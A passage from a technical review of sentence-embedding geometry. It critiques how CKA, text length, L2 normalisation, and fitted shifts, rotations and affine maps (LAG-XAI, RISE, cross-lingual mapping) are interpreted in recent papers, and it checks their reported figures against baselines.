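Centring would not be enough here either. When the vectors have far more coordinates than there are items, standard CKA is high even for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for random matrices, which for P coordinates on both sides simplifies to

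CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens per pair. With 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated random matrices would score about 0.999 on three tokens and about 0.995 on 20. The scores are this high because, in both matrices, each item's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other items, so K and L agree along their diagonals.

This undercuts the paper's claim that CKA reveals real convergence between languages. In Mistral-7B, the average CKA between English sentences and their translations was 0.9997, which Mitra and Kumar call almost saturated convergence. But unrelated data could score nearly as high, and the paper reports no control with shuffled tokens. A score so close to the maximum also has little room to vary with length, so the absence of a length effect in Mistral is weak evidence that length doesn't matter there. In CodeLlama-7B,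 the average CKA was 0.65 and varied a lot between problems, so the change in the length coefficient at least comes from a measure that had room to vary.

The usual fix is debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal and ranges from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They also compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images changed standard CKA little but brought debiased CKA to zero.

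Standard CKA can also give misleadingly high scores for language-model vectors. In experiments for *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to averaged token vectors or shuffling the matches between items raised the score. Debiasing has limits too. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular CKA estimator can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations when both the inputs and the neurons are samples from larger sets. This is a bigger concern for brain recordings than for Transformers, because we can read all of a Transformer's coordinates.

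Even a debiased CKA could not serve as a general measure of sentence similarity, because it needs matched items and two sentences with no words in common have none. When sentences share words, CKA covers only those words, which Mitra and Kumar acknowledge as a selection effect.

### The same comments at different lengths

Liu and Shu, whose Reddit comments introduced the length effect earlier, provide a more practical test. Their November 2026 paper re-examines an earlier study by Liu, which used mean-pooled DeBERTa to track the average cosine between comments in two political forums from 2019 to 2025. In that study, comments by conservative users appeared to become more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, with an increase of 0.0081 relative to the previous trend. Comments by liberal users changed far less.

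Liu and Shu suspected that comment length explained the apparent break in diversity. Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. Comments look more diverse under DeBERTa as they get shorter, so the apparent diversification stopped when the shrinking did, and the statistical model treated this change in trend as a break.

In the truncation test from the first section, DeBERTa's average cosine rose by 0.064 between 10 and 150 words, eight times the reported break. The average for BGE-base, an encoder trained to compare texts, rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612. The average for all-mpnet-base, which was also trained to compare texts, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 without a steady trend. Training for similarity may therefore remove the length effect or leave a large one.

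The DeBERTa values also show why the formula needs a sentence part. If we fit κ to the 10-word value alone and count words as tokens, we get κ ≈ 1.1, which predicts 0.99 at 150 words. The measured value is 0.968. A sentence part with about 3% of the energy of the common mean would account for the difference.

Liu and Shu also found that longer comments tended to have a higher cosine similarity to the average vector of the whole corpus. The correlation between this similarity and the logarithm of comment length was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

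As a second check, Liu and Shu built a placebo by replacing each comment in every group and month with a random one of about the same length, taken from any group and any month. This keeps the lengths and discards the topic, the period and the author's politics. For conservative users, the placebo series had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one. The placebo also reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups' changes (0.0072 of 0.0089).

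Short comments from 2019 and 2024 might still differ in content, so the third check held content fixed. Liu and Shu cut 8,000 long comments to match the lengths each group had written in each month. This artificial data, in which only length changes over time, reproduced 78% of the difference under DeBERTa and almost all of it under BGE. When they compared only comments of similar length, no significant difference remained under any of the three encoders.

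By contrast, answers on Super User and Unix & Linux, two technical question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and their average cosine under DeBERTa jumped. The placebo's average cosine jumped slightly more. A researcher would have reported that AI made answers more uniform, when the increase reflected only their greater length. The direction of the length effect also depends on the encoder. Under all-mpnet-base, the average cosine of these answers fell with length up to about 40 words.

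A single common mean doesn't explain the whole effect, because subtracting it leaves a dependence on length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the corpus mean from the DeBERTa vectors and normalised them again, the average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupy their own region away from the overall average. In the token model, this means that μ changes with length. The corpus mean is about right for medium-length comments, but subtracting it from very short or very long ones leaves a new shared direction within each group that makes them look alike.

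Such a shift could come from positional information, from the larger share of special tokens in short texts, or from attention, which works differently over 10 words than over 150. The length effect in BGE-base also seems to come from the network, since the effect is strong even though the model normally represents a text by its first token, without averaging.

### Does attention blur long texts?

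*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) attributes this similarity mainly to attention. The paper calls the tendency of long texts to cluster "length collapse" and links it to worse performance. For example, BGE correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative 75.6% of the time when they were under 100 tokens, but 59.0% of the time when they were 400 to 500 tokens.

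One explanation, borrowed from signal processing, treats the values of one coordinate across a text's tokens as a signal. The signal has a constant part, the average over the tokens, and a varying part, each token's deviation from that average. A low-pass filter keeps the constant part and weakens the varying part. Attention acts like a low-pass filter because it takes weighted averages, with positive weights that add up to 1. If a network applied the same weights repeatedly, all the tokens would end up the same.

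Zhou and colleagues prove that one attention step multiplies the total size of the deviations by at most σₐ‖W_V‖, where W_V is a matrix of learned weights and σₐ is the largest singular value of the attention matrix after its constant part is removed. Assuming that the attention scores behave like independent Gaussians, they derive an upper bound on σₐ that falls as the text grows. For long texts the bound is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the text length, so making a text ten times as long divides the bound by about 1.8. A falling bound does not prove that σₐ itself falls, so they measured σₐ in the last layer of five encoders. It fell with length in four and rose in the fifth, E5, though E5's accuracy on long reviews dropped too.

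There is a larger gap between the theorems and the conclusion. The filter makes the tokens within one text resemble each other, but this doesn't make different texts resemble each other, and mean pooling would average out the differences between tokens anyway. Texts converge only if their token averages converge, which the proof assumes. Zhou and colleagues justify this assumption by averaging vectors from BGE's embedding table, without attention. On three collections of scientific and medical texts, the average cosine between these averages rose with length, within a range of about 0.91 to 0.96. This supports their assumption, but it also shows that averaging word vectors is enough to produce the effect.

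The attention explanation is more convincing for first-token and last-token embeddings, where the only averaging happens inside the network. Zhou and colleagues tested three embedding models built on large language models, using texts from one question-answering collection. The average cosine similarity was higher among texts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens than among texts of up to 1,000 tokens, rising from 0.51 to 0.59 in one model, from 0.48 to 0.69 in another and from 0.75 to 0.85 in the third.

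Dividing attention scores by a number below 1 concentrates each token's attention on fewer others. In BGE, this lowered the average cosine between texts and improved benchmark results by 0.94% on average, with the best setting picked for each task. Attention therefore contributes to the similarity between embeddings, but the small gain suggests that correcting it does little for task performance.

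### Or is varied content to blame?

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains after normalisation to pooling texts whose content varies, and treats length as secondary. Its argument rests on two theorems about averages of sentence vectors.

The first concerns a single text. Let v₁, …, v_k be the normalised vectors of its sentences, C_pair the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two of them, and C_mean their average cosine distance from the pooled vector. Then

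C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair · (k − 1)/k).

The more the sentences in a text differ, the worse their average represents each of them. For ten sentences, the pooled vector is 0.05 away from a typical sentence when the average distance between sentences is 0.1, and 0.26 away when it is 0.5. Real encoders don't average sentence vectors, so the researchers also encoded ten-sentence texts whole. Across five encoders and five collections of text, the rank correlation between the average distance between sentences and the text vector's distance from a typical sentence was between 0.82 and 0.99.

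The second theorem covers a set of many texts. If we average each text's normalised vector with k others chosen at random from the set, the expected distance between the results is smaller than before, and it shrinks further as k grows. The guaranteed fall is tiny for a large set because the proof uses dot products. If S is the average cosine in the original set, the dot-product distance falls by at most (1 − S) divided by the number of vectors. Most of the increase in similarity appears only when we divide by the norms, which averaging has reduced.

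We can work out that step with the norm formula from the previous section. An average of n unrelated unit vectors with average cosine S has a squared norm of (1 + (n − 1)S)/n, and two such averages have an expected dot product of about S. Their cosine is therefore

nS / (1 + (n − 1)S).

This is Mitra and Kumar's formula for two texts of equal length, with sentences in place of tokens and κ = (1 − S)/S. If single sentences have an average cosine of 0.5, texts made of ten unrelated sentences would have an average cosine of 0.91. The two papers describe the same arithmetic at different scales, and what one paper calls length is the number of different things averaged.

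The researchers split arXiv abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into sentences, then built longer texts by repeating each sentence 2, 5 or 10 times, joining it to the sentences that follow it, or joining it to random sentences from the same source. With each of three encoders (bge-large, e5-large and all-mpnet-base), the average distance between texts fell in every case, least with repetition and most with random sentences.

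To explain the order, the paper defines semantic shift as the sum of the cosine distances between neighbouring sentences multiplied by the average distance between all pairs of sentences in the text. Repeated sentences have a shift of zero, and random ones usually have the highest. But the sum grows with the number of sentences, so for unrelated sentences the shift increases almost in proportion to length. The measure therefore cannot separate the effect of shift from that of length, except when sentences are repeated.

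The researchers also tested whether crowding harms search. For each of 1,000 sentences, they checked whether its nearest neighbours stayed the same when the collection consisted of the longer texts. The closest match almost never changed when texts were lengthened by repetition. For bge-large on the abstracts, it stayed the same in about 42% of cases when ten consecutive sentences were joined, and in about 57% when ten random ones were joined.

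The random texts did better on this measure even though they were more crowded, and the design of the test may explain why. In the consecutive version, each sentence appears in ten overlapping texts. A search that finds any of the ten has found the right passage, but the measure counts only one as correct. It therefore exaggerates the damage for consecutive sentences and gives little evidence about whether semantic shift is what hurts search.

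Varied content may explain why all-mpnet-base showed little effect when Liu and Shu cut comments to different lengths, but its embeddings crowded together when the texts were strings of random sentences. A comment that stays on one subject keeps its sentence part s however long it gets. In a string of random sentences, the sentence parts partly cancel, so the common mean dominates.

### Repeating a text

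Repetition is a useful test because it makes a text longer without adding new content. In the token model, a sentence repeated 100 times has exactly the same mean as the original, so its cosine with any other text should not change. If the cosine does change, the cause must be inside the network.

Zhou and colleagues compared a text repeating the word "dog" with one repeating "cat". The cosine similarity between their embeddings rose with the number of repetitions, up to 200, in all five encoders. In BGE it rose from roughly 0.4 to nearly 1. Neither varied content nor the averaging of independent words can explain this rise.

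Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, repeated whole sentences to make longer texts. They gave MiniLM, a small language model, contrastive training on pairs of Quora questions, nearly all shorter than 30 tokens. The embeddings of "What is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each text contained 100 copies of its question. For two questions with nearly the same meaning, about natural language processing and computational linguistics, the cosine rose only from 0.50 to 0.63. Repetition therefore narrowed the gap between the good match and the bad one from 0.44 to 0.21.

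MiniLM without the contrastive training did the opposite. Repetition lowered the cosine between its sentence vectors and made random token vectors less alike.

Xiao and colleagues trace the rise in similarity to the classification token at the start of the input. Repeating a text copies every token except this one, so attention shifts from it to the others. They show that the tokens which already receive the most attention gain the most, and argue that the text's embedding then drifts towards those few tokens. Their equations support a weaker conclusion, because the total attention on each copied word grows by the same factor. The words therefore keep their relative weights, and only the balance between the classification token and the rest changes. The derivation also omits positional information, which they say matters little after contrastive training.

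Their other explanation is that contrastive training pushes apart only the texts it sees. A model trained on short questions learns to spread out short texts, but nothing in its training keeps long ones apart. In the experiment, random token vectors from the tuned model were nearly isotropic for the original sentences and clearly anisotropic for the repeated ones. This effect could help explain why encoders trained for the same purpose respond so differently to length, but nobody has compared the well-known encoders by the lengths of their training texts.

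Ordinary texts get longer by adding new words, so repeating the same text reproduces only part of the effect of length. With bge-large on the arXiv abstracts, repeating a sentence ten times reduced the average distance between texts about a third as much as adding nine random sentences did.

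## How does normalisation change what a transformation between sentences looks like?

Researchers have asked whether a transformation such as negation, paraphrase or translation changes every sentence's embedding by the same rule. If a is the embedding of the original sentence and b that of the transformed one, a shift adds the same vector t to every embedding, so b = a + t. A rotation turns every embedding about the origin, so b = Ra, where R is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves norms and angles. An affine map, b = Aa + t, allows any matrix A as well as a shift, so shifts and rotations are special cases. Which rule seems to fit depends partly on how the researcher prepares the vectors.

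### The same change as a shift and as a rotation

Telling a shift from a rotation takes many pairs of vectors, because either one can map a single vector exactly onto another of equal norm. With many pairs, the norms matter. Suppose negation adds the same vector, of norm 0.5, to two sentence embeddings of norms 1 and 2, and that this vector is perpendicular to both. It turns the first embedding by arctan(0.5), or 26.6°, and the second by arctan(0.25), or 14.0°. The raw vectors show the same shift for both sentences, but after L2 normalisation only the two different angles remain, and a researcher would conclude that negation affects one sentence nearly twice as much as the other.

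A transformation can also look uniform after normalisation and uneven before it. If negation rotates every embedding by 26.6°, the difference vector has norm 0.46 for an embedding of norm 1 and 0.92 for an embedding of norm 2. Since the norm of a mean-pooled vector can depend on the number of tokens, differences in sentence length alone could cause this unevenness.

The effect of the shift also depends on its direction. L2 normalisation removes any part of the shift that lies along a sentence's own vector, since that part changes only the norm.

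The same geometry arises in steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal vectors while it writes, for example to make the text more positive. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out that adding a fixed vector changes both the angle and the norm, and that the angle reached depends on the starting norm. Choosing the added amount separately for each token to reach a target angle, then scaling the result back to its original norm, is equivalent to rotating the token's vector towards the steering direction.

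In seven language models, classifiers trained on normalised vectors detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as classifiers trained on raw vectors, while classifiers that used only the norm stayed near chance. The norm still affected the generated text. When steering was strong, a modest increase in norm made the text up to 1.8 times less surprising under the model. These results are for token vectors inside language models and don't transfer directly to sentence embeddings, but they suggest that discarding the norm loses little information about such concepts.

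### Differences on the sphere

After normalisation, a and b lie on the unit sphere, and the straight line between them cuts through its inside. The part of b − a that lies along a is

(b − a)·a = cos θ − 1,

which is negative unless the vectors are identical. Every difference therefore has a part of size 1 − cos θ that points inwards, back towards the origin, whatever the change in meaning. The rest, of size sin θ, is tangent to the sphere at a. For an angle of 44°, the inward part is 0.28 and the tangent part 0.69. The inward part accounts for (1 − cos θ)/2 of the squared norm of the difference, which is 14% here and 2.4% for a difference of norm 0.31.

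The logarithmic map removes the inward part. It keeps only the tangent direction and gives it the length of the arc from a to b:

log_a(b) = θ · (b − cos θ a) / ‖b − cos θ a‖,

with θ in radians. The exponential map reverses this by starting at a and following the arc in the given direction for the given distance.

When sentence embeddings lie in a cone, the logarithmic map gives random pairs of unrelated sentences tangent vectors with a nonzero average, because from most points in the cone the other points lie towards its centre. The differences b − a average zero for the same pairs, since each sentence is as likely to come first as second. If the random-pair cosine is c and the vectors spread evenly around their mean, the tangent vectors of two unrelated pairs have an expected cosine of about c(1 − c)/(1 + c), which is 0.17 at c = 0.5. A shared tangent direction is therefore weak evidence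 of a shared change in meaning unless a researcher compares it with random pairs.

The inward part already caused confusion with static word vectors. Researchers tested those with analogies, adding the difference "king" − "man" to "woman" and checking whether the nearest word was "queen". For an analogy "a is to a* as b is to b*", *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score of a candidate b* into parts, only two of which depend on b*. One measures how similar the differences a* − a and b* − b are. The other, for normalised vectors, equals cos(b, b*) − 1, which is the inward part again. It is higher the closer b* is to b, so a candidate can win just because it resembles b.

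Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, proposed baselines that leave out the difference vector. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that, for plural nouns, choosing the nearest neighbour of the third given word solved 70% of the analogies, and the full method improved on that by only 10%. The usual test also excludes the three given words as answers. Linzen found that without this restriction, accuracy fell to zero in 9 of 15 categories. The equivalent baseline for sentences is to predict that the embedding does not change, and any proposed transformation rule has to beat it.

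### What the common mean does to a fitted rotation

A narrow cone also makes transformations between sentences look like small rotations about the origin. If random pairs have a cosine of 0.99, replacing every sentence with an unrelated one from the same collection turns each vector by only about 8°. After centring, the angles between old and new vectors are spread around 90°.

Researchers usually fit a rotation by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which finds the orthogonal matrix that brings one set of vectors closest to another. If both sets share a large common mean, the matrix must leave that mean almost unchanged, because moving it would add a large error to every pair. The matrix can transform the remaining directions freely, but they make up little of each vector, so it acts almost like the identity on the embeddings.

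Inside such a cone, a shift and a rotation are also nearly the same. A rotation in the plane spanned by μ and t moves two vectors by the same amount if they have the same coordinates in that plane, and in a narrow cone all vectors nearly do. Centring separates the two. If the change is a pure shift, subtracting each set's own mean makes the two sets identical, so the best rotation between them is the identity.

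### Paraphrase as an affine map

In *LAG-XAI*, Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026) model paraphrasing as one affine map that applies to all sentences. Their data come from PIT-2015, a collection of tweet pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They count pairs rated 3 or higher as paraphrases and embed the tweets with all-mpnet-base-v2, which had one of the lowest random-pair cosines in Parupudi's comparison. The training set has 13,063 pairs and the test set has 4,727. They fit the map only to the paraphrases in the training set.

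The procedure starts by normalising every embedding. It then subtracts the mean of the first sentences from the first sentences and the mean of the second sentences from the second. Call the two resulting matrices X and Y, with one sentence per row. The matrix A comes from the equation

A(XᵀX + λI + ηJᵀJ) = YᵀX + λQ,

where Q is the orthogonal Procrustes solution for the same data. The weight λ pulls A towards Q. The rows of J are the main directions in which the centred pairs differ, and η is a weight of at most 1. Mazurets and colleagues describe the J term as making the map act along these directions. But it appears only on the left-hand side, where it shrinks the map's response to them, and it is tiny beside the λ values they used. The shift follows as t = μ_Y − Aμ_X, from the two means.

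Next they split A into an orthogonal matrix R and a stretch S, so that A = RS. They read R as a change of sentence structure, S as a change in the amount of information and t as a change of tone or context. Four numbers summarise the map:

- a deformation index, Def, which is the average distance of A's singular values from 1 and is zero if A preserves all distances
- an angle, θ = arccos((Tr(R) − n + 2)/2), where Tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries and n = 768
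- the sign of the determinant of A, which is negative if A includes a mirror reflection
- the norm of t

They score each pair by applying the map to the first sentence's embedding, normalising the result and taking its cosine with the second sentence's embedding. They measure quality by the AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

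The best setting had an AUC of 0.7713, a Def of 0.00025, an angle of 27.84°, a determinant of −0.836 and a shift of norm 0.384. Mazurets and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is locally isometric, meaning that it preserves distances, and that the angle is a geometric constant of the encoder. They also conclude that the negative determinant reflects a "semantic chirality", such as a switch from active to passive voice.

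### Do the numbers support it?

The near-zero deformation follows closely from the penalty. When λ is large, the equation for A gives approximately

A ≈ Q + (YᵀX − QXᵀX)/λ,

so A approaches an orthogonal matrix as λ grows, and its distance from one shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, whatever the data. The published search results match this.

| Penalty weight λ | Def | λ × Def | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
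| 100 | 0.01005 | 1.00 | 0.7686 |
| 500 | 0.00235 | 1.18 | 0.7709 |
| 1,000 | 0.00121 | 1.21 | 0.7712 |
| 5,000 | 0.00025 | 1.25 | 0.7713 |

The deformation falls by a factor of 40 as λ rises, while their product stays between 1.00 and 1.25. Even the smallest weight in the search was strong. The centred vectors have norms of about 1 at most, so the 768 eigenvalues of XᵀX sum to at most about 13,063 and average at most 17. A weight of 100 is about six times that average, and 5,000 is nearly 300 times. Weights this strong left little room for a stretch to appear, so the result doesn't show whether paraphrasing preserves distances.

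Mazurets and colleagues also compare the norm of A, 27.7, with that of t, 0.384, and infer that A accounts for most of the transformation. But every orthogonal matrix of this size has a norm of √768, or about 27.7, including the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged.

The reported angle and determinant can't both describe the same matrix under the stated formula. An angle of 27.84° requires a trace of 766 + 2 cos 27.84°, or 767.77. But an orthogonal matrix with a negative determinant has at least one eigenvalue of −1, and the other 767 add at most 767 to the trace, so the trace is at most 766 and the angle is at least 90°. The two numbers would be compatible if the software had computed arccos(Tr(R)/n) instead. The trace would then be about 679. That is a guess, but this angle would at least have a clear meaning, because Tr(R)/n is the average cosine between a randomly oriented vector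 and its rotated version.

The formula is a poor summary in any case, because it assumes a rotation in a single plane, while a rotation in 768 dimensions can act in 384 planes at once. A turn of 1° in every plane lowers the trace by 0.12, for which the formula gives 19.7°. A turn of 10° in every plane lowers the trace by nearly 12, which is beyond the formula's range, so the result is capped at 180°.

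We also can't learn much about active and passive voice from the sign of the determinant. Flipping one direction in which the embeddings hardly vary reverses the sign but barely affects the fit, so noise in the least important of the 768 directions can determine the sign.

Without the map (A = I and t = 0), the score is the ordinary cosine, and its AUC is 0.8405. The fitted map lowers this to 0.7713. Because the identity is itself an affine map, the best affine map must score at least 0.8405, so the gap measures how much the fitted map damages the comparison, not any non-linearity. Mazurets and colleagues instead interpret the result as showing that a linear model captures 80% of the encoder's non-linear ability above chance, and that the rest is lost in exchange for interpretability.

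There is reason to expect no useful map here, because paraphrase is symmetric. If the training data contained every pair in both orders, the two means would be equal and the matrix YᵀX would be symmetric. As long as paraphrases also covary positively in every direction, the best orthogonal matrix is then the identity and t is zero. Any other rotation comes from the order in which the dataset lists the tweets in each pair, or from noise. Noise is plausible, because the fitted map scored 0.95 on its own training data. Mazurets and colleagues diagnose overfitting in the separate maps they fitted to 15 topic clusters, whose score fell from 0.978 on the training data to 0.587 on the test data, but not in the global map.

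Their examples from a second Twitter collection support the same conclusion. For three pairs, they give the angle θ between the two embeddings and the distance from the map's prediction to the second embedding. The distance between the two embeddings before the map is applied can be calculated from the angle as 2 sin(θ/2).

| Pair | Angle | Distance without the map | Distance with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
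| Near copy of a headline | 13.62° | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| Reworded news about a baseball team | 42.08° | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Headline with a change of emphasis | 45.21° | 0.77 | 1.27 |

In every case the untouched first sentence was the better prediction, and the near copy suffered most.

A test for factual errors in chatbot answers uses the same distance. It flags a pair if the distance with the map exceeds 1.108, a threshold that 10% of true paraphrases in the Twitter test set exceed. It flagged 95.3% of 1,000 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval. In the published examples, however, the correct answer is often a single word such as "yes" or "no" and the invented answer a full sentence. Their distances, around 1.45, are close to √2, the distance between perpendicular unit vectors, so the test seems to detect that the two texts have little in common. The 10% false-positive rate comes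 from tweets, and nobody tested a short correct answer against a longer correct one. That comparison would show whether the method detects errors or only differences in form and length.

### Did normalisation matter for this encoder?

Mazurets and colleagues argue that L2 normalisation is essential because norms vary with sentence length, and without normalisation this variation would look like a stretch. The argument is reasonable in general, but they report no run without normalisation. If they used the standard release of all-mpnet-base-v2, which already normalises its output, their own normalisation step changed nothing.

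Normalisation also guarantees part of the isometry. If every vector has norm 1 before and after paraphrasing, no map that fits well can enlarge or shrink the whole set much. Finding that paraphrasing preserves norms would be more informative if the vectors had not been normalised.

### Translation

In *Linear Cross-Lingual Mapping of Sentence Embeddings*, Vasilyev, Isono and Bohannon (2023) reason that a good translation preserves meaning, so it should also preserve the similarity between any two sentences. With cosine similarity, the normalised embeddings in the two languages should differ only by a rotation. With distance between unnormalised embeddings, a uniform scaling and a shift are also possible, so a sentence's embedding a and its translation's embedding b are related by b = αTa + t, where T is orthogonal. A perfectly aligned multilingual encoder would need no map.

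To test this, they took at least 100,000 translated sentences per language from Tatoeba, embedded them with a multilingual sentence encoder and fitted an unrestricted affine map from English to each language. For six European languages, the map reduced the average distance between a sentence and its translation by roughly 7% to 13% on held-out Tatoeba sentences, but increased the cosine by only 0.003 to 0.009. The largest gain in cosine was 0.039, for matching English news titles to half of the article in another language. On Flores, a standard set of translations, the map reduced the distance for 71% to 93% of sentences, but raised the cosine for only about half in every language except Russian.

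Shrinkage explains part of this contrast between distance and cosine. The average scaling factor of the fitted maps ranged from 0.81 for German to 0.96 for Spanish. Least squares favours shorter predictions when it can't predict the direction exactly. For example, if two vectors of norm 1 have a cosine of 0.8, multiplying one by 0.8 reduces the distance between them from 0.63 to 0.60 without changing the angle. An affine fit can therefore appear to contract the embeddings for purely statistical reasons. The penalty in the paraphrase study suppresses this contraction.

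Vasilyev and colleagues measure how far A is from a scaled rotation by the average absolute cosine between its columns, which is 0 for an orthogonal matrix. It was 0.004 for Spanish, 0.019 for German, 0.032 for Japanese and 0.204 for Berber. Two random vectors in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029, so a random matrix would score about as well as the Japanese map. Only clearly lower values, like the Spanish one, are good evidence of orthogonality.

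The result also depends on the corpus. When United Nations documents replaced Tatoeba sentences, with the same encoder, the Russian value rose from 0.018 to 0.404 and the average scaling factor from 0.84 to 1.34. Vasilyev and colleagues treat deviations from a rotation as a sign of poor embeddings, and formal documents with very long sentences may well be harder to embed. But the encoder was the same in both tests, so the measured shape of the English-to-Russian transformation depends on both the encoder and the corpus.

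### Negation and the unchanged sentence

Negation, unlike paraphrase, has a direction, so a single rule for how it changes embeddings is more plausible. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tested negation in the text half of a model that matches captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept moved the embedding by 31% of its norm, and the difference vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62. If the embeddings were normalised, the part of each difference that points inward, toward the origin, makes up only 2.4% of its squared norm, so it can't explain the agreement between the difference vectors. "Not" therefore acts roughly like a shift, at least in short captions.

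The usefulness of a good prediction also depends on how far negation moves the embedding of the whole sentence. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a software check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. None of 56 edits that broke the meaning triggered it, with cosines ranging from 0.832 to 0.9997. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a clinical trial instruction gave 0.9608. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the encoder bge-large gave a sentence a cosine of 0.89 with its paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation.

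Such figures mean that a method that returns the original sentence unchanged would often score above 0.9 at predicting its negation. They do not show that encoders ignore negation, because a reversal often changes one word while a paraphrase changes nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals and faithful rewordings that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

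*Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites* (2024) fitted an affine model to pairs of sentences and their negations but omitted this control. The predicted embeddings had an average cosine of 0.79 with the real ones. For comparison, the paper reversed the sign of the original embedding, which gave −0.12. Reversing the sign of a vector reverses the sign of its cosine, so the unchanged embedding would have scored 0.12. The affine map clearly improves on that, but 0.12 is strangely low for a sentence and its negation, given the values above. The negations may have been heavily reworded. The constant part t could also account for much of the 0.79, because a map that always returns the average negated embedding scores well if those embeddings share a direction.

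### RISE: a rotation for each sentence

*Steering Embedding Models with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) is the most elaborate attempt to treat such changes as movements on the sphere. A later version, *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2026), appeared at ICLR. The method, RISE, learns a change such as negation in four steps, from pairs of a neutral sentence n and its changed version v.

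1. For each pair, compute the tangent vector log_n(v), the arc from the neutral sentence to the changed one.
2. Choose an orthogonal matrix R(n) that takes n to a fixed reference direction e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), and apply it to the tangent vector. All the tangent vectors now start from the same point.
3. Average them. The result, p, is the prototype of the change.
4. For a new sentence n*, turn the prototype back with the transpose of R(n*) and follow the arc from n* in that direction, using the exponential map.

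The method moves each sentence embedding by the same arc length, in a direction that depends on where it starts, rather than fitting a single rotation for all sentences.

Freenor and Alvarez tested RISE on 1,000 neutral sentences in each of seven languages, with a negated, a conditional and a more polite version of each, all written by GPT-4.5. They embedded the sentences with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, bge-m3 and multilingual BERT, and scored RISE by the average cosine between the predicted embedding and the real one. Across all combinations of training and test language, the average was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness. They also tested RISE on two English datasets with the same three encoders. It scored 0.93 to 0.96 on BLiMP, whose sentence pairs differ in a small grammatical feature, and 0.62 to 0.74 on SICK, whose pairs are labelled for entailment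 and contradiction.

What these scores mean depends on how close the sentences were to begin with. Let θ be the angle between n and v, φ the arc length of the prototype, and ψ the angle between the prototype's direction and the true one. Spherical geometry gives

cos(predicted, v) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ cos ψ.

With φ = 0, the prediction is the unchanged sentence and the score is cos θ. Suppose θ is 30° and the prototype's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one, which is high in hundreds of dimensions. The best possible score is then 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the unchanged sentence. Most of a high score can therefore come from the original sentence. We would expect the high results on BLiMP even if the sentences were left unchanged, because the sentences in each pair are nearly identical.

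The appendices do not report this baseline. They compare RISE with 10,000 random prototypes of equal size, which shows that the learned direction is better than an arbitrary one, but not that applying it is better than leaving the sentence unchanged. The comparisons also use a different score, a "normalized improvement" that the paper doesn't define. RISE gets 0.210 for English negation with OpenAI's model, and random prototypes get 0.041. The score can't be a cosine with the target, because a small random step from a nearby sentence leaves that cosine high. It can't be the gain over the unchanged sentence either, because random steps usually move the prediction away from the target and would score below zero. The random values are also identical for encoders with 768, 1,024 and 3,072 coordinates, although chance agreement between directions should shrink as the dimension grows.

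Other results fit the idea that the scores largely reflect the starting distance. When Freenor and Alvarez transferred prototypes from OpenAI's model to bge-m3, English scored 0.80 to 0.82 and Zulu 0.63 to 0.66 across the three kinds of change. They read this as a bias towards English. A simpler possibility is that the same edit moves a Zulu sentence further in bge-m3. The missing baseline would show whether it does.

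### How different is RISE from adding a vector?

Freenor and Alvarez compared RISE with two simpler methods. One is a Procrustes rotation, fitted once for all sentences, which did much worse than RISE on SICK. The other is a mean difference vector, which averages the changes without RISE's alignment step. In a negation detection test, a classifier trained on embeddings produced by RISE was right for 93.0% of 1,919 English sentences, against 87.2% for one trained on the mean-difference embeddings. The test did not include a classifier trained on the embeddings of real negated sentences.

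Freenor and Alvarez's comparison doesn't test their conclusion that methods which respect the curved surface of the sphere work better than linear ones. The Procrustes rotation respects that surface, because an orthogonal matrix maps the unit sphere exactly onto itself. Their mean difference vector also uses the logarithmic and exponential maps. The comparison leaves out the flat alternative, which would be a plain average of v − n followed by normalisation.

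There is also reason to think that RISE comes close to that plain average. One choice of R(n) that they give is the Householder reflection that swaps n and e₁. Applied to a tangent vector ξ, it changes ξ by a vector of norm

√2 |ξ₁| / √(1 − n₁),

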